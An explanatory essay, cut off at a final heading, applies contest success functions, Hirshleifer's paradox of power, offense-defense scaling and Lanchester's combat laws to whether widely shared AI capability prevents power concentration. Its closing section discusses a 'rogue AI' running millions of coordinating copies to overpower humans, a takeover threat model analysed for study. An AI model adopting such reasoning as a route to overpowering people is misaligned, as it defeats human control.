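# Contest Functions and Increasing Returns to Capability: When Spread-Out Power Stays Balanced

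## How to model a contest between unequal actors

Contest theory is the economics of rivals who spend resources to win something they cannot all have. Wars, lawsuits, elections, patent races and advertising campaigns are examples. Its main tool is the contest success function, a formula that converts the resources each contestant commits into a probability of winning or a share of the prize. Gordon Tullock introduced the best-known formula in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the effort that interest groups put into winning privileges from a government. Economists have since applied it to armed conflict, sport and research.

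These formulas bear on some people's hope that if many companies, countries and individuals hold comparable AI tools, none will be able to dominate the rest. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, told the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that democratisation of AI was "the only fair and safe path forward", according to Rediff's *OpenAI CEO hails India's 'incredible' AI growth* (2026). The Core reported his warning that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin". Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", but concedes that the trend runs the other way, because better systems need more compute, data and power, and few parties may be able to afford them. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, proposes sharing the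 best AI capabilities widely as one remedy, so that no actor is far ahead of everyone else.

The reply is that comparable tools are still not equal, and a small edge may be enough. 80,000 Hours itself worries that the first developer to automate AI research could entrench a lasting lead even with competitors close behind. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a newsletter article, describes a developer that makes its systems available to everyone and still captures almost all of the economic benefit. According to the article, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also hold over two-thirds of global AI compute, so access to the same models would not by itself give everyone the same resources. The hope and the reply can each be right about different contests, depending on how an edge in capability turns into an edge in outcomes.

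### Capability, edge and balance

Capability means anything an actor brings to a contest that raises its chance of winning or its share, such as troops, money, compute or skill. Some authors treat skill separately. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, for instance, represent one side's better fighting skills with a separate multiplier on its effort. In the ratio form, the formula those notes use for most of their examples, we can include the multiplier in capability without changing any result. The edge is the ratio of the best-equipped actor's capability to a rival's, so an edge of 1.1 means the best-equipped actor has 10% more capability than that rival. We assume for now that every actor commits all its capability.

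People use "balanced" more loosely, for at least three conditions. The first is survival, meaning that no actor can eliminate the others. The second is proportionality, meaning that the leader's share of outcomes does not exceed its share of capability. The third is stability, meaning that gaps between the actors do not widen over time. A market in which one supplier has 52% of the capability and 80% of the revenue fails on proportionality, though every rival may survive. Two armies whose chances of winning are exactly proportional to their strength meet the proportionality condition, but one may still destroy the other.

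A contest success function shows only how proportional the outcome of a single contest is to the actors' capabilities. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989) lets the function's output stand for either the probability of winning an all-or-nothing contest or the share of a divisible prize. The choice between these readings matters a great deal for survival. An actor that gets a 52% share leaves its rival with 48%, but if 52% is its chance of taking everything, one of the two will end up with nothing, and the near-even odds only make it hard to predict which one.

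### The ratio form

Tullock's formula gives contestant 1, against contestant 2, the probability

p1 = C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

where C1 and C2 are the two capabilities. Dividing p1 by p2 shows what this amounts to: the odds of winning equal the capability ratio raised to the power m. That is the ratio form, and m is the decisiveness of the contest. (Hirshleifer calls m the "mass effect parameter"; other authors write gamma or mu.)

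At m = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total capability. An exponent below 1 shrinks the more capable side's advantage, and an exponent above 1 magnifies it. As m falls towards zero, the outcome approaches pure chance. In the limit as m grows, the more capable side always wins, as it does in Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat.

With more than two contestants, each one's chance of winning is its own C^m divided by the sum of every contestant's C^m. The table shows these chances for a leader with 10% more capability than each rival. The last column shows the lead needed for a 55% chance against a single rival.

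| Decisiveness m | Odds against one rival | Chance against one rival | Chance against nine equal rivals | Lead that gives 55% against one rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 51% | 10% | 49% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 52% | 11% | 22% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 55% | 12% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.46 | 59% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 2.59 | 72% | 22% | 2% |
| 30 | 17.4 | 95% | 66% | 0.7% |

In this form, proportionality holds for every edge when m is 1 or less and fails for every edge when m is above 1, though only slightly when m is just above 1. Adding rivals does not restore proportionality. A leader facing nine equal rivals has about 11% of the total capability, yet it wins 22% of the time at m = 10 and 66% at m = 30.

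The last column is the most relevant to the word "comparable". Two AI tools that differ by 5% are nearly interchangeable in a contest with m = 1 but far from it when m = 30, where a lead of under 1% noticeably shifts the odds. Spreading the tools more widely shrinks the lead but doesn't change m, because m is a property of the contest, not of the contestants.

Economists have two kinds of reason for expecting a power of the capability ratio and not some other curve. The axiomatic reason comes from Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, lists the conditions:

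- Anyone who brings something has some chance.
- More capability raises one's own chance and lowers the others'.
- Only capabilities matter, not names.
- A contest among some of the actors does not depend on the capabilities of those outside it.
- Dropping an actor leaves the relative odds of the rest as they were.

Together these conditions imply that each actor's chance is some increasing function of its capability, divided by the sum of that function over all the actors. The form of the function is fixed if multiplying everyone's capability by the same number changes nobody's chances, a property that *New contest success functions* (2014) calls scale invariance. The odds between two actors then depend only on the ratio of their capabilities. A's odds against C also equal A's odds against B times B's odds against C, and the only continuous functions of a ratio that multiply in this way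 are powers.

Corchón accepts the other conditions as reasonable but doubts the one about dropping an actor. His counter-example is a league of three teams. Team 1 always does better than Team 2 in their two matches, and Team 2 always beats Team 3. Team 1 is as likely to lose both its matches against Team 3 as to win both. On points, Team 1 and Team 2 each win the league half the time. Without Team 3, Team 1 would win every time. So when many actors meet in pairs and some do badly against particular opponents, using a single exponent for the whole field can give the wrong chances for everyone.

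The other reason concerns luck. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) reviews models in which each contestant's performance is its effort times a random factor, and the best performance wins. For one family of random factors, the ratio form follows exactly, and a higher m means less luck. At m = 1, one standard deviation of luck (on a logarithmic scale) shifts the two sides' relative performance by a factor of about 6, far more than a 10% lead. The factor falls to about 1.2 at m = 10 and about 1.06 at m = 30, where it is smaller than the lead.

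Research races give a concrete example of m = 1. In a model by Baye and Hoppe that Jia and colleagues describe, each firm pays for a number of independent trials, every trial is a draw from the same distribution of ideas, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. Each trial is equally likely to produce the winner, so a firm with 10% more trials has 10% better odds. This result depends on the trials being independent, so it doesn't apply when a firm's early trials improve its later ones.

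### The difference form

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form wrong for many real struggles. It implies that a side which commits nothing loses everything to an opponent who commits anything at all, however little. But a nation may surrender in the expectation of keeping something, since even an unopposed victor finds it costly to locate and carry off all the spoils. His alternative is

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C2 - C1)))

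In this difference form, the odds depend on the absolute gap between the capabilities, and k sets how much each unit of the gap counts. With k = 0.04, a side with no capability keeps about 2% against an opponent with 100. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit clashes on an undifferentiated battlefield, with full information and weapons that stay fully effective, and the difference form to suit fights with refuges, poor information and a victor who tires or gets distracted. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) supports his view with periods when defence had the upper hand, such as medieval Europe and the First World War. These cases are evidence against the rule that a passive side loses everything, but they are weaker evidence for this particular curve, since many other formulas also leave the passive side with something.

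As in the earlier derivation, Skaperdas starts from the general conditions, but he replaces scale invariance with the requirement that adding the same amount to everyone's capability changes nobody's chances. If A's odds against C equal A's odds against B times B's odds against C, and odds depend only on the gap in capability, then they must be exponential in that gap. In the luck models, Jia and colleagues explain, performance becomes effort plus a random amount instead of effort times a random factor.

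That small change matters a great deal when both sides grow. With k = 0.04, a side with 110 against 100 wins 60% of the time, while a side with 1,100 against 1,000 wins 98% of the time. The ratio between the sides is 1.1 in both cases, so the ratio form would give both pairs the same chances at any m. At k = 0.04, the difference between the two sides' luck has a standard deviation of about 45 units, however large the sides are, so luck often outweighs a gap of 10 but rarely a gap of 100. Near equality, the difference form behaves like a ratio form with m equal to k times the capability level, so tenfold growth on both sides raises the effective m from about 4 to about 40.

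This property is troubling for the hope about AI, because rivals could match the leader's percentage growth every year and still see their chances of winning fall. Whether that happens depends on whether luck grows along with the contestants, which cannot be determined from either set of axioms. Corchón regards formulas built on differences as problematic because the chances change with the unit of measurement, such as dollars or cents. Rescaling k whenever the unit changes meets this objection, but k is then an empirical quantity that somebody has to measure. Other forms are also possible, and *New contest success functions* characterises a family of functions that satisfy a mixture of the two invariance conditions.

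### Three meanings of increasing returns

"Increasing returns to capability" can mean any of three things, and they do not all threaten balance in the same way.

"Increasing returns" sometimes means that m is above 1, so within one contest, a leader with 10% more capability gets more than 10% better odds. This is the sense in which the odds are not proportional to capability.

"Increasing returns" sometimes means convex returns within one contest, where each added unit of one's own capability raises the chance of winning by more than the unit before. Hirshleifer worked out where these returns stop. In the ratio form, there are none when m is 1 or less. When m is above 1, they end when one's capability reaches ((m - 1)/(m + 1))^(1/m) of the rival's, which is always short of equality: 58% at m = 2, 88% at m = 4, and 98% at m = 10. In the difference form, they end exactly at equality. Hirshleifer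 counted this in favour of the difference form, because in war the great gain comes from moving from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger.

In a two-sided contest of either form, therefore, the actor with convex returns is the one behind, because the leader is past the point where returns start to diminish. At m = 10, going from 100 to 110 against a rival with 100 adds 22 percentage points, and going from 110 to 120 adds 14. In a very decisive contest, a close follower therefore gains more from catching up than the leader gains from pulling further away, at least while both need the same resources to add a unit.

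And sometimes they mean compounding, in which today's advantage raises the growth of tomorrow's. This growth happens between contests and can occur at any m. 80,000 Hours describes an example, runaway AI research in which AI systems improve the systems that improve them. Compounding threatens stability first and the other forms of balance later. If m = 1 and each round multiplies the leader's percentage lead by 1.05, a 10% lead becomes 10.5%, then about 11%. The leader's chance of winning starts at 52% and reaches 72% after 57 rounds, when the edge is 2.6. With m = 10, a 10% lead gives the same 72% chance at once.

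Diffusion, the spread of capability from the leader to others, can prevent dominance that builds up over repeated rounds. If rivals copy enough to close about a twentieth of the lead in every round, the lead stops compounding and stays near 10%. A single contest with m = 10 has no later rounds in which to copy, so only a smaller lead at the start would help the rivals.

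## One-round contest theory: when actors choose how hard to fight

### One large actor against ten small ones

Suppose that one actor holds 10 units of capability and ten others hold 1 unit each. All eleven fight for the same prize, each for itself and with everything it has. In the ratio form, the large actor's expected share of the prize is

10^m / (10^m + 10)

because each small actor adds 1^m = 1 to the denominator. The large actor gets 24% at m = 0.5, 50% at m = 1 and 91% at m = 2. It holds half of all the capability, so its share is well below proportional at m = 0.5 and far above it at m = 2. If the ten small actors could pool their capability perfectly and fight as one, 10 units would meet 10 units, and the large actor would get 50% whatever the value of m.

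An actor with capability C has a weight of C^m in the contest. If we divide C equally among n actors, their combined weight is n × (C/n)^m, which equals n^(1-m) × C^m. The dividing line is m = 1, where the number of actors doesn't affect their combined weight. Dividing capability increases the combined weight when m is below 1 and reduces it when m is above 1. Ten actors with 1 unit each have the same combined weight as a single actor with 100 units at m = 0.5, 10 units at m = 1, and about 3.2 units at m = 2.

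Below m = 1, small actors do well without an alliance, and pooling would hurt them. At m = 0.5, it would cut their joint share from 76% to 50%. At m = 2, pooling would raise their joint share from 9% to 50%, so their position depends almost entirely on whether they can act together.

The difference form has no such fixed threshold, because it becomes more decisive as everyone's capability grows. With k at about 0.26, the large actor again gets 50%, but it gets 91% once everyone's capability has doubled.

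However, tools are hardly comparable when one actor has a tenfold lead. Against ten equal rivals, a leader with an edge of 1.1 gets 10% of the prize at m = 1, 21% at m = 10 and 64% at m = 30, about the same as against the nine rivals in the earlier table. In general, a leader takes half the prize from n equal rivals when its edge raised to the power m equals n. Against ten rivals, this requires m = 3.3 for an edge of 2, m = 5.7 for an edge of 1.5, and m = 24 for an edge of 1.1. A small edge can therefore produce dominance in a single round only if the contest is extremely decisive.

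Theory alone can't show whether such values occur. In their survey *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions for armed conflict. They also note that economists often restrict m to 1 or less for technical reasons. Much of the theory therefore assumes the range of m most favorable to small actors.

### Fighting over an outside prize

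So far every actor has committed all its resources to the fight. But resources used for fighting are not available for anything else, so a rich actor may not want to commit everything. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* work through a contest with m = 1 in which a rich nation and a poor nation dispute a resource neither owns yet.

Suppose a rich nation spends F1 and a poor nation spends F2 on a war over a prize worth b. One more unit of spending raises the rich nation's expected winnings by b × F2 / (F1 + F2)^2 and the poor nation's by b × F1 / (F1 + F2)^2. Each nation stops when another unit of spending would add exactly one unit to its expected winnings. Both nations meet this condition only when F1 = F2 = b/4. For a prize worth 100, each nation spends 25, has an even chance of winning and comes out 25 ahead on average, whether it owns 30 units or 3,000.

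The equality fails once the poor nation owns less than a quarter of the prize's value, because it then has too little to make its best response. If the prize is worth 100 units and the poor nation owns 16, it spends all 16 and the rich nation spends 24. The rich nation wins 60% of the time and gains 36 units on average, against 24 for the poor one. If both nations own less than a quarter of the prize's value, both spend everything, and their average gains are proportional to their resources.

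According to the notes, the equality is less paradoxical than it looks because the model assumes that a poor nation fights as skilfully as a rich one. If the rich nation's spending is 10% more effective per unit, both nations still spend equal amounts, but the rich nation's odds of winning become 1.1 to 1 and its average gain is 21% larger than its rival's. So in this contest a nation's odds rise in proportion to its effectiveness, even when extra wealth gives it no advantage. A better AI system might be more like extra effectiveness than extra wealth, if it makes each unit of effort achieve more.

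### The paradox of power

In many rivalries the prize is what the rivals produce, so fighting shrinks it. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) observed that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer or larger ones. He argued that this happens because the poorer side has reason to put a larger share of its resources into the fight.

In the simplest version, two sides start with resources R1 and R2. Each divides its resources between production and fighting effort, F1 and F2, and takes the other's choice as given. One unit put into production yields one unit of output. All the output goes into a common pool, so its total is

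Y = R1 + R2 - F1 - F2

and the fighting efforts divide Y according to the ratio form. Side 1's expected income is p1 × Y.

One more unit of fighting effort raises side 1's share by m × p1 × p2 / F1. It also reduces output by one unit, of which side 1 would have received p1. Side 1 stops adding effort when the gain equals the loss:

m × p1 × p2 × Y / F1 = p1, which gives F1 = m × p2 × Y

The same reasoning for side 2 gives F2 = m × p1 × Y. Dividing side 1's equation by this one gives F1/F2 = p2/p1. In the ratio form, p2/p1 also equals (F2/F1)^m. Both equations hold only if F1 = F2, so the two sides fight equally hard and split the output evenly, however unequal their resources.

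This is because a side with a larger share of the output loses more when output shrinks. Whichever side fought harder, most of the output it destroyed would belong to the richer side.

With p1 = p2 = 1/2, the equations give Y = (R1 + R2)/(m + 1), and each side spends m/(m + 1) times the average of R1 and R2 on fighting. The poorer side must be able to afford this, which requires

R1/R2 ≤ (m + 2)/m

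with side 1 as the richer side. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the same limit in their derivation: the poorer side's resources must exceed m/(m + 2) of the richer side's.

For example, when m = 1, a richer side with 60 units and a poorer side with 40 each put 25 into fighting. The richer side produces 35 and the poorer side 15, for a total of 50, and each ends up with 25. They end up equal, but fighting has used up half of their combined resources. If neither had fought, they would have kept 60 and 40, so the poorer side has gained only relative to the richer side.

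The next table shows how the limit and the cost change with decisiveness.

| Decisiveness m | Resources spent on fighting | Largest edge that leaves both sides equal | Income per side, from 100 units between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 5.0 | 33 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.0 | 25 |
| 2 | 67% | 2.0 | 17 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 95% | 1.1 | 2.4 |

A side with 10% more resources therefore gets no advantage until m passes 20. If both sides had to commit everything, that side would win 87% of the time at m = 20. Letting the sides choose how much to commit protects the weaker one very well, but at high m almost nothing is left to share.

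Past the limit, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and the richer side starts to earn more. With 80 units against 20 at m = 1, the richer side spends about 25 on fighting, and the incomes are 31 and 25. The richer side has four times the resources but only about 1.2 times the income. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that Hirshleifer called full equality the strong form of the paradox and a narrowing of the gap the weak form.

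Hirshleifer found that the weak form also fails if the conflict is decisive enough, because the richer side then gains relative to the poorer one. For the 60 to 40 split, the equations above give a threshold of about m = 6.2, where the richer side's share of income reaches 60%. At m = 10 it gets 72%, but total income is then so small that this share is only about 11.5 units, down from the 60 it started with. Proportionality holds up to a much higher m than in the forced fight, where it fails as soon as m exceeds 1.

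### What the paradox depends on

The derivation assumes that the two sides' outputs simply add up. Hirshleifer's full model also covers economies in which the two sides' work is complementary, as when two countries trade parts for the same machines. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, a reconstruction of the model in the programming language R, sets out the production function:

Y = A × (E1^(1/s) + E2^(1/s))^s

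where E1 and E2 are the productive efforts, A is overall productivity and s measures complementarity. At s = 1 the outputs just add up. When s is larger, the side that produces more gets less out of each additional unit, because the other side's contribution is the scarce one. Fighting then costs the richer side less than before, and it fights harder. At s = 2 and m = 1, a side with 60 units against 40 gets about 54% of the income instead of half. Closer economic ties therefore reduce the poorer side's relative gain, although the richer side's share is still below its share of resources.

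What the leading side is better at also matters. Garfinkel and Skaperdas let one side be more productive and find that the more productive side fights less, because it gives up more output for each unit it diverts to weapons. At m = 1, a side that is twice as productive wins only 41% of the time. In this model, then, an AI system that helps only with production would reduce its owner's chance of winning.

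If the system makes fighting more effective instead, its owner needs less effort and moves some into production. As long as both sides still produce something, the algebra of the last section gives odds equal to the effectiveness ratio raised to the power m/(m + 1), an exponent that is always below 1. With equal resources and m = 10, a side whose fighting effort is 10% more effective wins 52% of the time, compared with 72% if both sides had to commit everything to fighting. The advantage is not dampened this way in the contest over an outside prize, where fighting destroys none of the prize. A race for a new market or an unclaimed resource may therefore favour the leader more than a struggle over existing output.

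The number of actors changes the result too. Suppose the actor with 10 units and the ten with 1 unit each can now divide their units between producing and fighting. At m = 1, the small actors put everything into fighting, while the large one puts in about 4 units and produces 6. It gets 29% of the output, compared with 50% in the forced fight. Its share reaches half only when m is about 1.6, and at m = 2 it gets 64% instead of 91%. Every actor also loses most of what it started with. At m = 1, the large actor ends with 1.7 units and each small one with 0.4. If the small actors pooled perfectly, the large actor would end with 5 units and each small one with 0.5. The large actor would gain most from its rivals' alliance because they would stop fighting one another.

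These results assume that the winner takes only the current output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that fighting can change the rivals' positions long afterward, and that an actor who cares enough about the future may therefore choose open war over a settlement that both sides would prefer in the short run. A richer side that can eliminate its rival for good has a reason to fight harder than the paradox implies, and this matters most in sequences of wars. Experimenters have since tested the prediction about effort in the laboratory.

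### When the weaker side gives up

In the ratio form, no side gives up entirely, because a side that commits nothing loses everything to even a token effort, and a token effort is easy to contest. Complete peace is also impossible, because if neither side arms, the smallest commitment raises a side's share from half to everything.

Hirshleifer showed in 1989 that both outcomes can occur in the difference form, where one more unit of effort raises either side's chance by the same amount, k × p1 × p2, which is never more than k/4. With k = 0.04, one unit adds at most one percentage point. Suppose the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and effort costs 1 per unit. A percentage point is worth 1 to the second side, so effort can at best break even and that side commits nothing. The first side commits about 66 units and gets 93% of the prize, while the second gets 7%. In a ratio-form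 contest with m = 1, the shares would be 80% and 20%.

The sides here differ in how much they value the prize, but a difference in costs works the same way. If both value the prize at 100 but one pays a quarter as much per unit of effort, they make the same choices as before. An AI system that cut one party's lobbying or litigation costs to a quarter would put that party's rival in the position of the side that gives up.

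A small difference in valuations can be enough to make the second side commit nothing. With k = 0.04 and valuations of 110 and 100, the first side commits about 16 units and gets 65% of the prize, compared with 52% under the ratio form with m = 1. This result depends on how the valuations compare with 100, though. If both were below 100, neither side would gain from committing effort, and they would share the prize equally without a fight. If both were well above 100 and close together, neither side would submit, and at least one would choose its effort at random to keep its rival from predicting it.

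Submission violates proportionality, but it lets the weaker side keep 7% of the prize without spending anything, which may help that side survive if 7% is enough to live on.

### How long unregulated rivalry lasts

Hirshleifer (1995) took up the question of survival in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*. By anarchy he meant a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. A book version of the article (Hirshleifer, Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2009) gives examples including international struggles over resources, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, claim jumping in the California gold rush, and elephant seals fighting over females. Anarchy in this sense can be quite orderly, with stable territories and known strengths.

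According to Hirshleifer, anarchy lasts only if returns to fighting effort diminish strongly (m is sufficiently low) and each participant's income stays above the minimum needed to remain viable. Otherwise anarchy gives way to a more organised system, such as a hierarchy, or to what he calls amorphy, in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea live like this because their food moves too much for any fish to guard a territory.

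The two conditions are connected, as the simple version of the paradox of power shows. Two sides with 100 units between them each end up with 50/(m + 1). If each needs 15 to survive, both survive at m = 1, where they have 25 each, but not at m = 4, where they have 10 each. The highest m at which both survive is about 2.3. Above that, both fail because arming uses up what they need to live on, even though their incomes are equal and neither has defeated the other.

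More participants make this worse. If n equal actors all fight over their joint output, the same derivation gives each an income of R/(1 + m(n - 1)), where R is what each started with. At m = 1, each of two actors keeps half its starting resources, and each of eleven keeps an eleventh. The assumption that everyone can seize everyone else's output is extreme, and secure property, distance or a shared defence would reduce the loss. Still, the result weakens the case for balance through diffusion. Dividing capability among more actors here changes the total available to share as well as how they share it, while in the forced fight it changed only how they shared the prize.

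If AI raises everyone's productivity enough, it may satisfy Hirshleifer's viability condition by keeping incomes above the minimum even when much of the output goes into rivalry. But higher productivity does not lower m, so it cannot satisfy his other condition, that m be low enough.

### Attackers and defenders

The contests so far treat the two sides alike except for their resources, skills or motives, but often one side only has to hold what it has. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a simple way to add a defender's advantage to the ratio form: multiply the defender's weight by a number φ between 0 and 1, and the attacker's by 1 - φ. The defender's chance of winning is then φ when both commit the same amount. If φ is 0.75, the attacker needs three times the defender's capability for an even chance at m = 1, but only 1.7 times at m = 2 and 1.12 times at m = 10. A defensive advantage that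 would protect a small actor in an indecisive contest may therefore help it little in a very decisive one.

In this formula only the ratio of the two sides' capabilities matters, so doubling both changes nothing. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined what happens when that assumption fails, using simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both models, when the two sides invest more, the attacker benefits if investment is low and the defender benefits if it is high. They call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive.

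In land warfare, an army too small to cover its whole front leaves gaps that an attacker with somewhat more troops can exploit. The gaps disappear once the defender has enough troops to cover the front. A small calculation shows the same logic for software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently with equal skill. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

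| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 10% |

The edge is 1 in every row, yet the attacker's chance of success rises from 10% to 94% and then falls back. The level of investment also determines how much an edge helps. When the attacker and the defender each find 1% of the flaws, doubling the attacker's rate to 2% nearly doubles its chance of success, to 18%. When the defender finds 99%, even an attacker that finds every flaw succeeds only 10% of the time, because hardly any flaws are left to exploit.

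*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that such effects may help explain the security implications of AI applications that essentially scale up existing capabilities. If AI lets both sides search for flaws a hundred times faster, defenders who now find very few flaws could face a dangerous period before they gain the advantage, while those who already find most of theirs should benefit immediately.

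The calculation assumes that the defender can repair the weak points it finds. Some can only be watched, such as the entrances to a city or the employees who might fall for a fraud. Suppose the defender can guard at most three of the ten weak points, however many it knows about. As both sides get better at searching, the attacker's chance of success then rises towards certainty and never falls, because the attacker eventually finds all ten and the defender can still guard only three. Better search on both sides therefore helps the defender when repairs are easy and permanent, but helps the attacker when weak points need constant guarding.

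Forgery shows a similar split, depending on what the inspector can check. If the inspector can test the property that matters, such as the purity of a metal, better detection tools on both sides favour the inspector, because a perfect test would catch every fake. But a forger with the same tools has the advantage when the inspector can judge only by appearance, as with a photograph whose origin nobody can trace, because the forger can keep adjusting the fake until it passes.

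A stronger defence doesn't always make states better off, because the balance between offence and defence also affects how much they spend on arms. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose their arms levels and then decide whether to attack. States fare best when defence has a large advantage, since a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. They fare worse when offence has a large advantage, because war is likely, though the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and less costly. They fare worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence requires heavy arming and the wars that occur are larger, longer and more destructive. If AI weakens a strong offensive advantage without removing it, states could therefore end up worse off.

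## Lanchester's equations: numbers, quality and concentration

A contest success function gives each side a chance of winning without describing the fighting that produces it. In *Aircraft in Warfare*, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916) instead worked out how fast two forces destroy each other and derived the winner from that. His equations bear most directly on survival, because in them the battle continues until one side has nothing left.

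### The square law

Suppose that forces of A and B units shoot at each other. Each unit of the first force destroys a enemy units per minute, and each unit of the second destroys b. Then

dA/dt = -bB

dB/dt = -aA

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing at it. Its own numbers do not affect its loss rate, because every enemy can always find a target. Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes the two right-hand sides equal, so aA × dA/dt = bB × dB/dt. It follows that

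aA² - bB² = constant

throughout the battle. If this quantity is positive at the start, it can never become negative, so A cannot reach zero first and the first force wins. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls aA² and bB² the fighting strengths of the two sides.

With equal quality, a force of 1,100 destroys a force of 1,000 and keeps √(1,100² - 1,000²) = 458 units, a loss of 642. Most of this advantage builds up during the battle. When the smaller force is down to 500, the larger one still has 678, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.1 to 1.36. When the smaller force has 100 left, the ratio is 4.7. Every unit the smaller side loses reduces the fire on the larger side, which then loses units more slowly. Lanchester noted that equality is unstable for this reason, and that "any advantage secured by either side will tend to augment".

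A single battle can therefore be extremely decisive because advantages compound inside it.

### The linear law

Lanchester contrasted this with fighting by sword and shield, where one man ordinarily faced one man. A general could bring twice as many men to part of the field, but about equal numbers would be using their weapons at any moment. If n pairs are fighting, the first force loses bn men per minute and the second loses an, whatever their reserves. Their losses stay in the ratio b to a, so

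aA - bB = constant

With equal quality, each side loses one man for every man it kills, and 1,100 men beat 1,000 with 100 left.

Unaimed fire also leads to the linear law. Gunners who shell an area without seeing their targets hit more of them when the area holds more. The first force then loses bAB units per minute and the second loses aAB. Both rates contain the factor AB, so the losses again stay in a fixed ratio. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to ancient combat and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

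| Edge, with equal quality | Share of the larger force that survives, square law | Share that survives, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 14% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 42% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 33% |
| 2 | 87% | 50% |

The smaller force loses everything in every row, so it does not survive under either law when the edge is above 1. The laws differ in how much of its own force the winner loses, which matters a great deal if the winner has another opponent to face.

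### Quality against numbers

In the expression aA², strength is proportional to quality and to the square of numbers, so, as MacKay points out, a force that is three times as effective loses to one that is twice as numerous. If 2,000 ordinary units fight 1,000 of the better ones, the strengths are 4 million and 3 million, and 1,000 ordinary units survive. Under the linear law, the strengths are 2,000 and 3,000, so the better force wins with 333 units left.

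*Aircraft in Warfare* explains the difference with an example in which one machine gun does the work of sixteen rifles. Replacing 1,000 riflemen takes 250 machine-gunners, rather than the 63 or so you would get by dividing 1,000 by sixteen. With a quarter as many men to shoot at, the enemy aims four times as much fire at each one. Each gunner therefore lasts a quarter as long as a rifleman would, and in that time does the work of only four riflemen.

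Range can therefore decide the winner. Suppose 100 machine-gunners face 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both sides fire at an area, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner they hit, and the gunners win with 25 left. If the riflemen get close enough to aim at individuals, they win even after losing half their number in the advance, because 600² (360,000) is greater than 16 × 100² (160,000).

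*A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) states that extra soldiers can easily offset a lack of skill under the square law but not under the linear law. Having 10% more soldiers offsets an enemy's 21% advantage in skill under the square law, but only a 10% advantage under the linear law.

The same arithmetic shows when cheaper units are the better purchase. If a unit has quality q and price p, a budget M buys M/p units, which have a fighting strength of q(M/p)² under the square law. The best purchase is therefore the unit with the highest q/p². A unit at half the price of another is the better purchase if it has more than a quarter of the other's quality, while under the linear law it needs more than half.

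RAND applied the square law to aircraft in a 2026 report. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, RAND compared 300 advanced autonomous fighters with 950 cheaper drones, where each fighter was nine times as lethal as a drone. The drones win, with a strength of 902,500 against 810,000. The article also cites RAND's estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 could cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. If both sides spent the same amount, the J-20 would have to be 22 times as effective as the robotic fighter to break even under the square law, but only 4.7 times as effective under the linear law. The choice of law therefore matters more than the exact price, and Horwood, MacKay and Price conclude from several air campaigns that air combat does not follow a tactical square law.

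Units that do no damage can still strengthen a force. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force is its average quality times the square of its total numbers, provided the enemy spreads its fire evenly. Adding 100 harmless decoys to 100 aircraft doubles their strength, because average quality halves but the square of the numbers quadruples. The decoys draw half the enemy's fire, so the real aircraft survive longer.

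### Copies of AI agents

Software is unusually easy to copy. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI because there are more of us?*, an AI safety FAQ, argues that a computer able to train one human-level AI could run several million copies of it, given the ratio of training to running costs in 2023. It adds that numbers help only if the units coordinate, and that copies of one system may do so more easily than people with different motives.

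Lanchester's equations, which the FAQ does not use, suggest that if fights between AI agents resembled aimed fire, an actor with the same model as its rival and enough compute for twice as many copies would have four times the fighting strength. An actor with a weaker model that is much cheaper to run might also do better than a comparison of model quality would imply.

This conclusion holds only where many copies can act on the same target at once and where losses last. An owner who can restart a disabled copy within seconds has not lost a unit in Lanchester's sense. The work must also be divisible. *Can AI Quantity beat AI Quality*, a forum post about digital theft between AIs, gives each AI an Elo rating, a measure of skill used in chess, and adds the ratings of AIs that cooperate. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so two agents rated 1,200 would beat one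 rated 2,000 ten times out of eleven. Adding ratings greatly overstates the advantage of numbers. Two chess players rated 1,200 who consult each other play far below the level of a master rated 2,400. Searching a large program for flaws is easier to divide than choosing a single good move, so numbers probably count for more there.

### Fighting rivals one at a time

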